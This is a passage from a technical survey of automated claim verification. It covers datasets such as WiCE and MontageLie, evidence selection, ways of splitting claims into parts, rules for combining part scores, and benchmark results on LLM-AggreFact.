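Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) built the *WiCE* dataset from claims that people had written for other purposes. Each claim is a sentence from Wikipedia, and its evidence is the web pages that Wikipedia cites for it, about 120 sentences per claim on average. A language model split the 1,967 claims into 5,377 sub-claims.

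In one example, Kamoi and colleagues check the claim that a woman was the only member of a health agency's board to vote against a pay rise for its chief executive. One sentence of the cited article reports that all the members present except one voted in favour. The next names her as having voted against. A verifier needs both sentences, because the first doesn't name her and the second doesn't rule out other opponents.

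Crowd workers labelled each sub-claim as supported, partially supported or not supported. They also marked the sentences that supported it and, for partially supported sub-claims, the words that lacked support. Five workers judged each item in the development and test sets, and three judged each training item. A claim counts as supported only if all of its sub-claims are. In the development set, 33% of claims and 56% of sub-claims were supported.

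Sub-claims with at least partial support averaged 1.9 supporting sentences, and claims averaged 3.1. The figure for claims pools the evidence for all their sub-claims, so it doesn't mean that a typical fact needs three sentences. In a sample of 50 claims with at least partial support, 68% required some inference beyond paraphrase, compared with 24% in a sample from FEVER and 8% in one from VitaminC.

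These rates are probably higher than for Wikipedia as a whole. The researchers dropped claims that the language model couldn't split, and claims for which an older NLI model found every sub-claim entailed. They kept 16.3% of the claims they started with.

The table shows how well verifiers separated supported claims from the rest. All the models are versions of T5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters. The human scores come from 50 claims that the researchers checked themselves.

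| Method | Claims: F1 | Claims: accuracy | Sub-claims: F1 | Sub-claims: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 83.3 | 92.0 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| Always "supported" | 49.6 | 33.0 | 71.6 | 55.8 |
| Single sentences, not trained on WiCE | 48.0 | 41.9 | 77.6 | 71.8 |
| Chunks, not trained on WiCE | 64.3 | 75.1 | 83.4 | 79.6 |
| Single sentences, trained on WiCE | 58.0 | 62.8 | 81.2 | 77.3 |
| Chunks, trained on WiCE | 72.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 | 85.0 |
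| Seven selected sentences, trained on WiCE | 72.9 | 79.9 | 88.4 | 87.0 |
| Annotators' evidence, trained on WiCE | 78.0 | 84.4 | 88.7 | 87.7 |

The single-sentence and chunk methods keep the highest score for each claim, as in SummaC. On whole claims, a model that read single sentences and was not trained on WiCE had a slightly lower F1 than a program that accepts every claim. Chunks of up to 256 tokens did much better.

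Joining the seven best sentences into one premise, much as R2F does with five, beat using chunks by at most about two points on any measure. Chunks may do so well because the supporting sentences are often close together, as in the article about the pay rise, but chunks can't help with supporting sentences that are 20 pages apart.

The researchers also tested GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, on 100 claims and 100 sub-claims with the annotators' evidence. It beat the trained T5 on sub-claims (92% accuracy against 89%) but did worse on whole claims (77% against 88%), so having the right sentences was not enough. The much newer checker that Pavlíček and colleagues tested also made most of its errors when given the complete evidence (56 of the 62 on claims that had evidence).

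### Choosing sentences as a set

Testing every combination of sentences would avoid the problem of judging each sentence on its own, but a 120-sentence document already has 7,140 pairs, and each pair tested is another chance of a false match.

Kumar tried the search on a small scale, testing all ten pairs among the five paragraphs retrieved for each HotpotQA question. The NLI model recognised complete evidence well when the hypothesis included the correct answer. The average entailment probability was 0.54 for the two needed paragraphs together, 0.13 for one of them with an irrelevant paragraph, and 0.03 for two irrelevant ones. But in the practical version, where the hypothesis left the answer blank, the highest-scoring pair was correct only 44% of the time. A small language model answered questions no better from the chosen pair than from all five paragraphs, and on MuSiQue it did significantly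 worse with the chosen pair.

Mathur, Bhat and colleagues (2022), in *DocInfer*, trained a network to build up a set of evidence one sentence at a time:

1. The network represents the document as a graph that links, among others, neighbouring sentences and sentences that mention the same people or things.
2. It scores the paragraphs for relevance to the claim and drops the weakest.
3. It picks the sentence with the highest score, updates a list of numbers that represents the sentences chosen so far, and rescores the rest in the light of that list.
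4. It stops when the next sentence would exceed the verifier's input limit, and the verifier reads the chosen sentences together.

For the Acme claim, the sentence about Alder could score higher once the network had chosen the one about Mira's birth. Most datasets don't mark the right sentences, so the researchers used reinforcement learning, in which the network tries out selections and is rewarded for good ones. The reward is higher if a separate NLI model reaches the right verdict from the selection. It also rises if the selected sentences are linked by shared names or if the selection resembles the claim, though rewarding resemblance could work against the sentence about Alder.

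On DocNLI, this system scored an F1 of 72.3, against 61.3 for RoBERTa-large on truncated documents. F1 fell to 64.9 when the network chose all the sentences in one step, so choosing each sentence in light of the others seems to help.

On contracts, DocInfer beat SpanNLI, the model built for ContractNLI, with F1 scores of 89.1 against 83.4 for entailment and 38.2 against 35.7 for contradiction. But the average of its two scores, about 63.7, is the same as Schuster and colleagues got from a sentence model that was trained on contracts and simply kept the highest sentence score. Many of ContractNLI's 17 fixed hypotheses may need only one clause, which would leave little to gain from choosing several.

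Another approach builds the NLI model's hypotheses from sub-questions instead of the original question. MuSiQue supplies a sub-question for each link, comparable to "Where is Alder?". With hypotheses built from the original question, Kumar's NLI model was close to chance at finding the paragraph for a later link (AUC 0.55). With MuSiQue's sub-questions, it reached 0.84. When a language model wrote the sub-questions from the original question and the top search result, the AUC rose to only 0.64. These sub-questions helped on questions with two links, but not on those with more.

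### Training on claims that join several facts

Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FactCG*, suspected that verifiers do badly on claims that require reasoning across several sentences because they rarely see them in training. They used GPT-4o to extract linked facts from documents, each a relation between two entities, and counted how many connected facts each claim involved. Among claims that language models had written from source documents, 49% to 57% joined two or more facts, depending on the writing task, compared with 29% in the synthetic training data of MiniCheck, a leading small verifier. These counts don't show how many sentences a claim needs, because one sentence can state several linked facts.

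To make harder training data, the researchers took a chain of three or four linked facts from a document and had GPT-4o write a claim that covered the whole chain. The document and claim together form a supported example. GPT-4o then deleted one of the facts from the document, which made the same claim unsupported. In the Acme case, the altered document would no longer contain Mira's place of birth. The labels follow from the construction, so they don't depend on a model's ability to check claims. The researchers also turned questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue into claims.

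They added this data to MiniCheck's and trained three verifiers on the mixture, each based on a different language model. The table compares these with the MiniCheck versions and with AlignScore, an older verifier. The first column of scores gives the average balanced accuracy over the 11 datasets of the LLM-AggreFact benchmark, and the second gives balanced accuracy on WiCE, one of those datasets.

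The last two columns come from a test on supported WiCE claims that need more than one sentence of evidence. The researchers deleted a sentence from every evidence group, so that the document no longer supported the claim, and ran the verifier again. "Accepted" is the share of claims the verifier accepted with the full document, calculated from the published figures. "Then rejected" is the share of those accepted claims that it rejected after the deletion.

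| Verifier | Average of 11 datasets | WiCE | Accepted | Then rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 72.5 | 66.2 | 76% | 18% |
| MiniCheck, RoBERTa | 74.4 | 73.7 | 71% | 34% |
| FactCG, RoBERTa | 75.4 | 72.1 | 45% | 54% |
| MiniCheck, DeBERTa | 74.1 | 76.5 | 70% | 38% |
| FactCG, DeBERTa | 77.2 | 80.9 | 76% | 45% |
| MiniCheck, Flan-T5 | 75.5 | 76.0 | 78% | 37% |
| FactCG, Flan-T5 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 71% | 46% |

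The new data raised the benchmark average by one to three points, and the DeBERTa version beat GPT-4o (75.9). The researchers ran each experiment once and tuned the threshold separately for each dataset, so the smaller gains are uncertain. The average is also a poor measure of how well models combine facts. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) analyses 24,100 reasoning traces for claims in this benchmark. The most common strategy by far was finding a passage that matched the claim, and combining several pieces of information was much rarer.

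The deletion test is more revealing. The DeBERTa version of FactCG improved both at accepting supported claims and at rejecting them once a sentence was missing. The RoBERTa version's 54% is less impressive because it had accepted fewer than half of the claims in the first place. Even the best verifiers accepted about half of their claims after a necessary sentence was removed. Their original verdicts on those claims were correct, but can't have depended on combining all the evidence.

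### Names, sums and dates

Sentences also depend on each other through words such as "she", "the company" or "the agreement", whose meaning depends on other parts of the text. To test how much this matters for finding the evidence for a claim, Kamoi and colleagues trained one model to judge evidence sentences on their own and another to judge them with 128 tokens of surrounding text. F1 was 49.0 without the surrounding text and 67.4 with it.

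Adding the text around the claim made no such difference, probably because the cited pages were already about the right subject. In an open search, a claim that begins "The fresco is of figures" could match pages about many different frescoes. The researchers found that rewriting such a claim to stand alone can require a lot of extra detail, which defeats the purpose of splitting it into short statements.

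In other cases the verifier has to calculate something the document doesn't state. Lei and colleagues give the example of a shop that is open on Monday and Tuesday, and a claim that it is open two days a week. Their chains of linked facts can't represent this step, because no relation in the document corresponds to "two days". Mathur and colleagues report that DocInfer fails on questions about time and on analytical reasoning, even though it selects its evidence as a set. WiCE doesn't help measure this ability, since none of the 50 sampled claims required a calculation, compared with 30% of the claims sampled from VitaminC.

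The format in *SAFE* (2026), a framework for checking answers that draw on several passages, keeps finding facts apart from calculating with them. Each step either takes one fact from one passage and cites it, or performs one comparison, calculation or inference on earlier steps. A check of the claim that Marlby spent £11 million on its bridge and its school would have three steps:

1. The council accounts put the bridge repairs at £4 million.
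2. A news story puts the school at £7 million.
3. The total is £11 million.

A human reader can then see whether an error lies in a figure or in the sum.

### Two documents in two languages

The evidence can also be spread over documents in different languages, for example when a French newspaper reports how an attacker planned a shooting and an English one reports the weapons. Yuan and colleagues built their dataset of paired news documents to test this. It has 25,410 examples in 26 languages, covering 370 news events, with equal numbers of entailed, contradicted and neutral claims.

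The researchers started from an existing collection of news reports and machine-translated English articles into 25 other languages. GPT-4o wrote the claims, and graduate students checked them using only the English versions, so they didn't have to know the other languages. Two students labelled each training example, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.71. Nobody checked whether a translation had changed a detail that decided the label.

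Yuan and colleagues also built a verifier that splits each document into clause-like units, links them by their role in the text (such as cause or elaboration), and connects units with similar embeddings across the two documents. Its macro F1 was 68.95, about 3.5 points above R2F. Without the graph of linked units, the score fell to 51.37. A model that saw only the claims scored 35.84, close to the 33 expected from guessing, so the wording of the claims alone is little help in predicting the labels.

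Translating all the documents into English raised the verifier's score by less than two points. Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model that the researchers had also trained on the data, gained more, rising from 59.86 to 67.34. When they trained their verifier on one language and tested it on another, it scored between 47 and 60 across the 20 pairings of five European languages, and R2F scored between 22 and 50.

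The dataset tests the ability to combine documents less than its design suggests. F1 was still about 63 with only one of the two documents, and the researchers report a gain of at least 7% from using both. The instructions to GPT-4o allowed entailed claims that each document supports on its own, as well as claims that need both, which may explain why one document is often enough.

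## Splitting a claim and combining the verdicts

An NLI model that evaluates a long claim in one pass can miss a single false statement in it. *CREDENCE* (2026) explains that strong evidence for two of a claim's three statements can outweigh the contradiction of the third, so the model accepts the claim. R2F guards against this by scoring each sentence separately and keeping the lowest score. Other methods of splitting a claim and combining the verdicts can each introduce their own errors.

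### Sentences, atomic facts and qualifiers

Splitting a text into sentences is easiest because it doesn't require rewriting anything, but one sentence can contain several statements. FActScore, introduced by Sewon Min and colleagues in 2023, uses a language model to rewrite a text as atomic facts, short sentences that each convey one piece of information. It then calculates the share of these facts that the evidence supports. RefChecker instead extracts triples of a subject, a relation and an object.

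Very small parts can lose the conditions under which a statement holds. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, compare three systems on the statement that France, as of 2026, has 64.5 million people excluding its overseas departments:

| System | Parts |
|---|---|
| RefChecker | "France has population of 64.5 million", plus a separate triple for the year and another for the exclusion |
| VeriScore | The whole statement as one part |
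| TriQua | "France has population of 64.5 million", with the year and the exclusion attached as qualifiers |

RefChecker's first triple is a different claim from the original, so a source that counts the overseas departments gives a higher figure and could seem to refute it. VeriScore keeps the conditions, but one wrong year makes the whole part fail, and the verdict doesn't show which detail was wrong. In TriQua, the verifier sees the triple with its qualifiers and marks the wrong component. Each component counts as one unit, so a wrong year would leave two of the three units supported.

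A part must also make sense by itself, as the claim about the unnamed fresco showed. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* tells the model to rewrite each sentence so that it makes sense alone before splitting it, using only the original question and two sentences on either side. If the model can't rewrite a sentence this way, it must report that instead of guessing.

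Adding context can also introduce errors. Liu and colleagues had a judge model examine the parts extracted from 200 GPT-4 answers on varied subjects. VeriScore's parts were most often readable on their own (98.0%, against 95.4% for TriQua), but more of them misstated the original text (3.0%, against 1.5%), and a manual check found that VeriScore sometimes added details missing from the original. TriQua produced about 50 parts per answer, so even at 1.5%, an average answer had 0.7 parts that the original didn't support.

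### One sentence split two ways

Suppose the evidence is this invented report:

> The Marlby bridge project cost £5 million, of which £1 million paid for a footpath. Cars have used the bridge since 3 May, but lorries must wait until August.

The following claim is true: *Excluding the footpath, the Marlby bridge project cost £4 million, and the bridge reopened to cars on 3 May.*

| Split | Part | Verdict |
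|---|---|---|
| Bad | The Marlby bridge project cost £4 million. | Refuted: it cost £5 million |
| Bad | The figure leaves out the footpath. | Not enough information: which figure? |
| Bad | It reopened to cars on 3 May. | Not enough information: what reopened? |
| Good | Excluding the footpath, the Marlby bridge project cost £4 million. | Supported |
| Good | The Marlby bridge reopened to cars on 3 May. | Supported |

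In the bad split, the verifier judges every part correctly, but a checker that requires every part to be supported still rejects a true claim. Losing a qualifier can also make the checker accept a false claim. The claim that the Marlby bridge reopened to *all* vehicles on 3 May is false, but if the splitter shortens it to "the Marlby bridge reopened on 3 May", a verifier will probably accept it.

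Splitting a claim too far can also distort its score. Zheng and Lee (2025), in *Reasoning-CV*, gave GPT-4o the claim that Cristiano Ronaldo and his team lost all their international matches. The model returned that claim and a second one, that Ronaldo has a team. The addition does no harm if every part must be supported, because the false part still fails. But if the score is the share of supported parts, the original claim scores 50% even though it is false.

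### Evidence on whether splitting helps

By 2024 the results conflicted. *QuanTemp* (2024), a benchmark of real claims about quantities, found that splitting raised macro F1 by 31.6%. *MiniCheck* (2024) split claims into two to four atomic facts each and found almost no change for GPT-4 and mixed results for specialised verifiers. Because splitting required two to four times as much computation, the paper advised against it until it clearly improved accuracy.

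In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) tried to explain the disagreement. They sorted splitting errors into lost context, ambiguity, excessive splitting and changed meaning, and found that splitting helps weak verifiers more than strong ones. A strong verifier can already handle a claim with several statements, so splitting the claim helps little, and the splitter's errors still reduce accuracy.

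Zheng and Lee's results fit this account. They tested MiniCheck-7B with gold evidence, so the search couldn't be at fault:

| Test set | Whole claim | Split claim |
|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS | 89.5 | 85.7 |
| HoVer, two linked articles | 82.6 | 78.4 |
| HoVer, three | 71.7 | 61.7 |
| HoVer, four | 67.0 | 53.1 |
| HealthVer (claims about COVID-19) | 55.6 | 49.5 |

On HoVer, splitting did more harm as claims depended on more linked facts. For example, a checker that doesn't yet know who founded Acme can't usefully split the claim "the founder of Acme was born in France", because "the founder was born in France" nearly repeats the whole claim and "someone founded Acme" is trivial.

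Zheng and Lee instead trained an 8-billion-parameter model to reason through the whole claim step by step before answering. It averaged 85.4 on these five test sets, against 73.3 for MiniCheck-7B without splitting and 80.0 for OpenAI's o1-preview. They trained it on other examples from the same datasets, which probably explains part of its lead. Still, it checked the facts in a claim one at a time without splitting the claim.

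Results on numerical claims also changed as models began to reason at length. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) combined splitting with test-time scaling, generating several lines of reasoning and choosing the best. Splitting the claim into yes/no questions now lowered performance. Some questions concerned side issues and drew the reasoning away from the disputed figure, and the lines of reasoning already covered different aspects of the claim.

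### The best size of a part

Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, measured the size of a part by its *atomicity*:

$$\text{atomicity} = \log_2(\text{number of facts})$$

A part with one fact has atomicity 0, and a part with four facts has atomicity 2. The researchers took facts that people had extracted from AI-written biographies and repeatedly merged them in pairs to make claims of up to 16 facts. They also split single facts into near-trivial statements such as "String exists" and assigned these an atomicity of −1. At each atomicity level, they measured the verifier's confidence, which is the gap between the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false".

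With retrieved evidence, Llama 3 8B was most confident on claims containing one fact, an older 7-billion-parameter Llama on claims containing two, and a T5 model trained for fact-checking on claims containing four, so a fixed splitting prompt can't suit all three.

Lu and colleagues then trained a small network to decide whether to split each part in two again. Its reward was the change in the verifier's confidence, which can be computed without human labels. On claims of two or four facts, confidence rose by 0.07 on average compared with four fixed prompts. Accuracy rose by 0.12, but only on text from the search assistant PerplexityAI.

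The paper calls the effect on ChatGPT's text negligible, but its table looks worse than that. For claims of four facts, the learned splitter's accuracy averaged 0.64 over three versions of the verifier, against 0.83 for the fixed prompts, although confidence rose. A likely reason is the mix of labels. Several fixed prompts have the same accuracy, 0.835 on ChatGPT's claims and 0.392 on PerplexityAI's, as would happen if the verifier had rejected every claim in each set. In that case most of the ChatGPT claims are unsupported and most of the PerplexityAI claims are supported, so a splitter that makes the verifier more likely to accept claims would lower accuracy on the first set and raise it on the second. Balanced accuracy would have separated the two effects.

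*Distill and Align* trains a splitter with rewards for both correct verdicts and well-formed parts. Across six test settings, its 8-billion-parameter model reached a macro F1 of 71.75 with 8.1 parts per text. FActScore's prompt scored 65.5 with 22.9 parts, and the splitter of Lu and colleagues scored 65.9 with 1.7. VeriScore's prompt, without any training, scored 69.8 with 8.3 parts, so most of the gain over FActScore came from using parts of moderate size and keeping the qualifiers.

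### Matching evidence to the parts

Splitting a claim should also let the verifier read only the evidence relevant to each part, but many pipelines attach the same block of evidence to every part. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, February 2026) tested how much the difference matters.

They used 399 rumours from Twitter about breaking news, each with articles published within two days of the event. GPT-3.5 split the rumours into 1,169 parts. Three doctoral students labelled each part true, false or unverified and marked the fewest sentences that justified the label. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model then judged the rumours as wholes, given different combinations of this material:

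| Input to the model | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole claim with all its evidence | 0.564 |
| Parts with correct labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Parts with correct labels, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Parts without labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.581 |
| Parts without labels, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |
| Parts with predicted labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.434 |
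| Parts with predicted labels, each with its own evidence | 0.596 |

Splitting a claim clearly beat checking it whole only when the parts had both their own evidence and correct labels. When the labels were correct but the same evidence was repeated for every part, the gain was 0.023, which was not statistically significant. When the labels came from a model, splitting with repeated evidence did far worse than not splitting. On MMM-Fact, a larger benchmark without annotated parts, splitting with repeated evidence lowered macro F1 from 0.755 to 0.688.

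The best row is an upper limit because human annotators supplied both the labels and the evidence. When a model predicted the labels and the evidence stayed the same, the score was about 0.03 higher than for checking the whole claim, a difference smaller than the variation between runs (a standard deviation of 0.036). Even with the annotators' labels, the model scored only 0.627, so knowing which parts were true wasn't always enough to reach the right verdict on the rumour. The rumours' labels came from the original dataset and the parts' labels from the new annotators, so the two may not always agree. A language model also combined the parts' labels into a verdict, and Akhter and colleagues left the comparison with fixed rules to later work.

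They also argue that a verifier should answer "unverified" when in doubt. A small graph-based network did so for 35% of parts, compared with 16% for Qwen. It judged individual parts less well (a macro F1 of 46 against 57), yet with matched evidence its labels led to nearly the same final score, 0.584 against Qwen's 0.596. However, the network's results varied widely between runs, and it recognised only 4% of the false parts, against Qwen's 31%, so this kind of caution avoids false alarms mainly by missing false statements.

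### Splitting only some sentences

Two systems from August 2026 try to limit the damage. TriQua keeps qualifiers attached, as described above. On ClearFacts, a collection of short claims with their evidence supplied, it generally beat VeriScore and RefChecker, but checking the whole claim was still better:

| Method | Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | Qwen3.5, 122 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No splitting | 86.2 | 87.6 |
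| TriQua | 85.9 | 83.5 |
| VeriScore | 83.6 | 82.5 |
| RefChecker | 81.1 | 81.5 |

The scores are F1 in per cent. TriQua lost mainly by rejecting supported claims, since it rejects an entire claim if one component fails. One main purpose of splitting is to improve the search, which this test gives it no chance to do. The other is to grade long texts. On 157 ChatGPT biographies, TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by 0.082 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.090 for VeriScore and 0.085 for RefChecker, so how the text was split made little difference there.

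ElementCheck, by Wang and colleagues, checks the connections in a sentence one by one only if the sentence is complicated. To decide, it represents the sentence as a graph, with people, things and dates as points and the stated connections as lines. A sentence counts as complicated if its graph has disconnected parts or its two most distant points are more than three steps apart. With GPT-4o-mini, this rule cut the share of sentences sent for a second search from 58.6% to 21.4%, while balanced accuracy stayed at about 71%.

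On the sentences that all the compared systems covered, ElementCheck beat VeriScore by five points of balanced accuracy with three labels and tied with it with two. It made 26 model calls per text, compared with VeriScore's 45. The graph seems less important than the decision to split fewer sentences. When the researchers chose the same share of sentences for the detailed check by length, by number of entities or at random, balanced accuracy fell by less than one point.

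### From passages to parts

A checker combines scores twice, first across the passages it has processed for each part of the claim and then across the parts. The first step usually uses either the highest entailment probability or the difference score of Oukelmoun and colleagues, which is the highest entailment probability minus the highest contradiction probability.

Suppose one passage refutes a part of the claim with a contradiction probability of 0.95, and the model wrongly gives another passage an entailment probability of 0.70. The part passes if its score is the highest entailment probability, 0.70, but fails if the highest contradiction probability is subtracted, which gives −0.25. Subtraction can also cause a true part to be rejected. If a true part has an entailment probability of 0.95, but the search also returns a passage about a different bridge that the model scores as a contradiction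 at 0.90, the part's score drops to 0.05.

Dixit and Pandey keep the two maxima separate. Their checker chooses among true, false and uncertain by applying a threshold of 0.60 to each maximum and a margin of 0.10 between them, so it can answer "uncertain" when the evidence on both sides is closely matched. When it ranks candidate answers, it also averages the six highest entailment scores, which favors claims that several passages support.

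### From parts to a verdict on the text

The table compares four rules for combining part scores $s_1, \dots, s_m$ on two 20-sentence texts. In the first, every sentence scores 0.95. In the second, 19 sentences score 0.95 and one sentence with a false detail scores 0.05.

| Rule | Formula | All 20 at 0.95 | One at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | $\min_i s_i$ | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{m}\sum_i s_i$ | 0.95 | 0.905 |
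| Product | $\prod_i s_i$ | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Geometric mean | $\left(\prod_i s_i\right)^{1/m}$ | 0.95 | 0.82 |

The mean score for the text with the false detail is (19 × 0.95 + 0.05)/20 = 0.905, so a threshold of 0.5 accepts it. Each sentence counts for less as the text gets longer. FActScore's share of supported facts is also an average. It would give this text 95%, which is a fair grade for a biography but doesn't help find the false sentence.

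Multiplying the sentence scores catches the false detail but also rejects the accurate text. If the scores were true probabilities and independent, their product would be the probability that every sentence is correct, which is small for long texts even when each sentence is very likely right. At 0.95 per sentence, the product falls below 0.5 for any text of 14 sentences or more.

The geometric mean corrects for length, but this costs it most of its sensitivity to a single false sentence. The false sentence in this 20-sentence text would have to score less than about 0.0000025 to bring the text's score below 0.5. Oukelmoun and colleagues, who use this rule with the difference score for each part, add a cut-off so that the system flags the whole text if any part scores zero or less. This solves the problem for contradictions, but a detail the source never mentions scores close to zero, on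 either side. The system flags the text if the detail scores −0.01, but passes it with 0.82 if the detail scores 0.05.

On a set of news summaries, their system caught 96% to 100% of the summaries that contained errors, depending on which model split the summaries, and 58% to 64% of the summaries it flagged did contain errors. When the same NLI model checked each summary whole, it caught 52%, and 83% of the summaries it flagged contained errors. The two versions also divided the source article differently, so splitting the summaries may not explain the entire gap.

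The minimum gives the right answer in both columns of the table, but only because the verifier there scores every true sentence high. With the 5% rate of independent false alarms assumed earlier for R2F, the chance that an accurate article of 20 sentences gets at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

The minimum rule therefore flags 64% of accurate articles. To bring this down to 5%, the verifier could wrongly reject only about 0.26% of true sentences, roughly one in 390. A stricter standard for rejecting a sentence reduces wrong rejections, but the verifier then misses more false details. Real errors also tend to cluster, for instance in articles on subjects the evidence covers badly, and the rule would then flag fewer accurate articles than the formula gives. If all the errors fell in the same articles, the figure would be 5%.

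False alarms can also make a checker look better than it is. If an article has one false sentence and 19 true ones, and the verifier catches 80% of false sentences with the same 5% false alarm rate, the checker flags the article with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.95¹⁹, or 92%. The 12 percentage points above 80% come from articles where the verifier missed the false sentence and flagged a true one, which sends anyone following up the alarm to the wrong sentence.

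The number of parts matters for the same reason. At a 5% error rate per part, the 8.1 parts per text from *Distill and Align* would produce a false alarm in 34% of accurate texts, and FActScore's 22.9 parts would do so in 69%. Smaller parts help only if they are easier to verify and the error rate per part falls enough to offset their greater number.

With three labels, the usual equivalent of taking the minimum is ElementCheck's rule that one refuted part refutes the whole claim. *CREDENCE* gives the same rule in one passage but describes a majority vote in another. A majority vote would pass a claim with two supported parts and one refuted part, which is the error that splitting was meant to prevent.

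### True statements that add up to a false story

Checking a text part by part assumes that it is accurate if all its parts are. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, show how this assumption can fail. In their example, Mike is violent towards Amy, the two break up, and Amy later goes out with John. A misleading version puts the outing first, so that it seems to have provoked the violence. Each event happened, so a checker that looks up the events one at a time finds support for all of them.

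They built a benchmark, MontageLie, from 1,303 television transcripts and literary texts that people had already summarised. GPT-4o-mini turned each summary into a list of events in order. A program then shuffled the list, and the model wrote a new summary one event at a time, with instructions to present each event as happening after the previous ones. The degree of shuffling is the share of event pairs in the wrong order:

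$$\text{ShuffleD} = \frac{\text{pairs in the wrong order}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

At the easiest of four levels, 80% to 90% of pairs are in the wrong order, and at the hardest, 5% to 15% are. Two annotators checked 200 of the results and found that at least 96% at each level differed in meaning from the true summary, while at least 98% kept the events intact.

The table gives AUC, here the probability that a method scores a true summary above a shuffled one. Guessing gives 50%.

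| Method | What it checks | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore with GPT-4o-mini | Atomic facts | 50.5 |
| SummaC, simple version | Sentences | 51.6 |
| AlignScore | Sentences | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | The whole summary | 64.2 |
| DoveScore with GPT-4o-mini | Facts and their order | 65.3 |

FActScore did no better than chance, and the same language model did better when it read the whole summary. In the hurricane report, by contrast, reading sentence by sentence exposes the false detail.

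DoveScore is the reply from Zheng and colleagues. It separates events from descriptive facts, such as the number of hearts an octopus has, for which order doesn't matter. It checks every fact as usual and then has a language model list the supported events twice, once in the order in which they happen according to the source and once according to the summary. The order score is $S_{EO} = 1 - \text{ShuffleD}$ for those two lists, and the final score is

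$$\alpha \cdot S_E \cdot S_{EO} + (1 - \alpha) \cdot S_D$$

where $S_E$ and $S_D$ are the shares of events and descriptive facts that the source supports, and $\alpha$ is the share of all facts that are events. If the story about Amy consists of just the three events, and the misleading version moves the outing from last to first, two of the three pairs are in the wrong order. All the events are true, so FActScore's score would be 1, and DoveScore's would be 1 × 1 × 1/3 ≈ 0.33.

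In practice DoveScore beat the whole-summary reading by only one point, and it was slightly worse than the best whole-summary reader at the hardest level (57.9 against 59.2). Zheng and colleagues think the sorting step needs the most work. They also point out that language models wrote all the misleading texts, so results could differ on propaganda written by people. The strongest models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may do considerably better.

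Another approach is to extract the connection as a separate part. If the splitter writes "Mike became violent after Amy went out with John", an ordinary verifier can refute it. The prompt in *Distill and Align* has the model identify causal, temporal and other relations before it splits a sentence, and TriQua's qualifiers include causes and sequences. Both work best when the text states the connection. If the text only implies it by placing two sentences side by side, the splitter has to infer it as readers would.

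Checking the order of statements doesn't catch every misleading article. Suppose an article reports that the county cut its inspection budget in March and that the Marlby bridge closed in June. Both statements are true and in the right order, so DoveScore would give them full marks, but many readers will conclude that the cut caused the closure. If the bridge closed for repairs that the county had scheduled years earlier, the article misleads them. To detect this, a checker would need to work out what the whole passage implies, treat that as a further claim and search for evidence about the cause. Checking sub-claims also can't detect that an article has left out an inconvenient fact, because no sub-claim corresponds to what is missing.

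## How accurate current verifiers are

Researchers often test their verifiers on different claims, evidence and labels, which makes the results hard to compare. LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark Lei and colleagues used to test FactCG, has a public leaderboard of verifiers tested on the same claims. Its test split contains 29,320 claims from 11 datasets. Each claim comes with the document to check it against, so the verifier doesn't have to search for evidence. Like DocNLI, the benchmark uses two labels, and human annotators marked each claim as supported or not supported.

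Language models wrote nearly all the claims, with the main exception of those in WiCE, which come from Wikipedia. *MiniCheck* introduced the benchmark in 2024 with ten of the datasets, and the maintainers added RAGTruth later, according to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) copied the leaderboard's best scores in November 2026. The table compares the balanced accuracy of nimble-v4-max, the system with the highest average, with that of GPT-4 in 2024.

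| Dataset | Claims | Number | Unsupported | GPT-4 (2024) | nimble-v4-max (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Texts written from supplied material | 16,371 | 1,269 | – | 90.5 |
| ExpertQA | Answers to experts' questions | 3,702 | 731 | 59.2 | 60.4 |
| LFQA | Long answers to questions | 1,911 | 790 | 83.1 | 89.0 |
| REVEAL | Steps in a chain of reasoning | 1,710 | 1,310 | 87.8 | 89.0 |
| FactCheck-GPT | Single facts from AI answers | 1,566 | 1,190 | 79.9 | 80.2 |
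| ClaimVerify | Search engines' answers | 1,088 | 299 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| TofuEval-MeetB | Summaries of meetings | 772 | 150 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| TofuEval-MediaS | Summaries of interviews | 726 | 172 | 71.4 | 73.3 |
| AggreFact-CNN | News summaries of several sentences | 558 | 57 | 66.7 | 67.6 |
| AggreFact-XSum | One-sentence news summaries | 558 | 273 | 76.5 | 78.6 |
| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences | 358 | 247 | 80.4 | 87.1 |

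The overall score is the unweighted average over the datasets. GPT-4 averaged 75.3 on ten of them, and nimble-v4-max averaged 79.5 on all 11. On the ten datasets both were tested on, nimble-v4-max scored about three points higher, and two thirds of that gain comes from WiCE, ClaimVerify and LFQA. Scores on ExpertQA and AggreFact-CNN have barely changed.

Weighting the datasets equally makes some claims count far more than others. RAGTruth has more than half of the claims but only one eleventh of the weight. The 57 unsupported summaries in AggreFact-CNN determine half of that dataset's score, so each counts for 0.08 points of the overall average, compared with 0.0003 for a supported RAGTruth claim.

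### Training a small verifier on synthetic data

An AI-written answer can contain dozens of statements, so checking it with a large model may cost more than writing it did. *MiniCheck* aimed to match GPT-4 with a much smaller verifier. Ordinary NLI datasets have few claims that combine several facts, each spread over several sentences, so the researchers had GPT-4 help build such examples. One method starts from a claim that a person wrote:

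1. A language model splits the claim into atomic facts.
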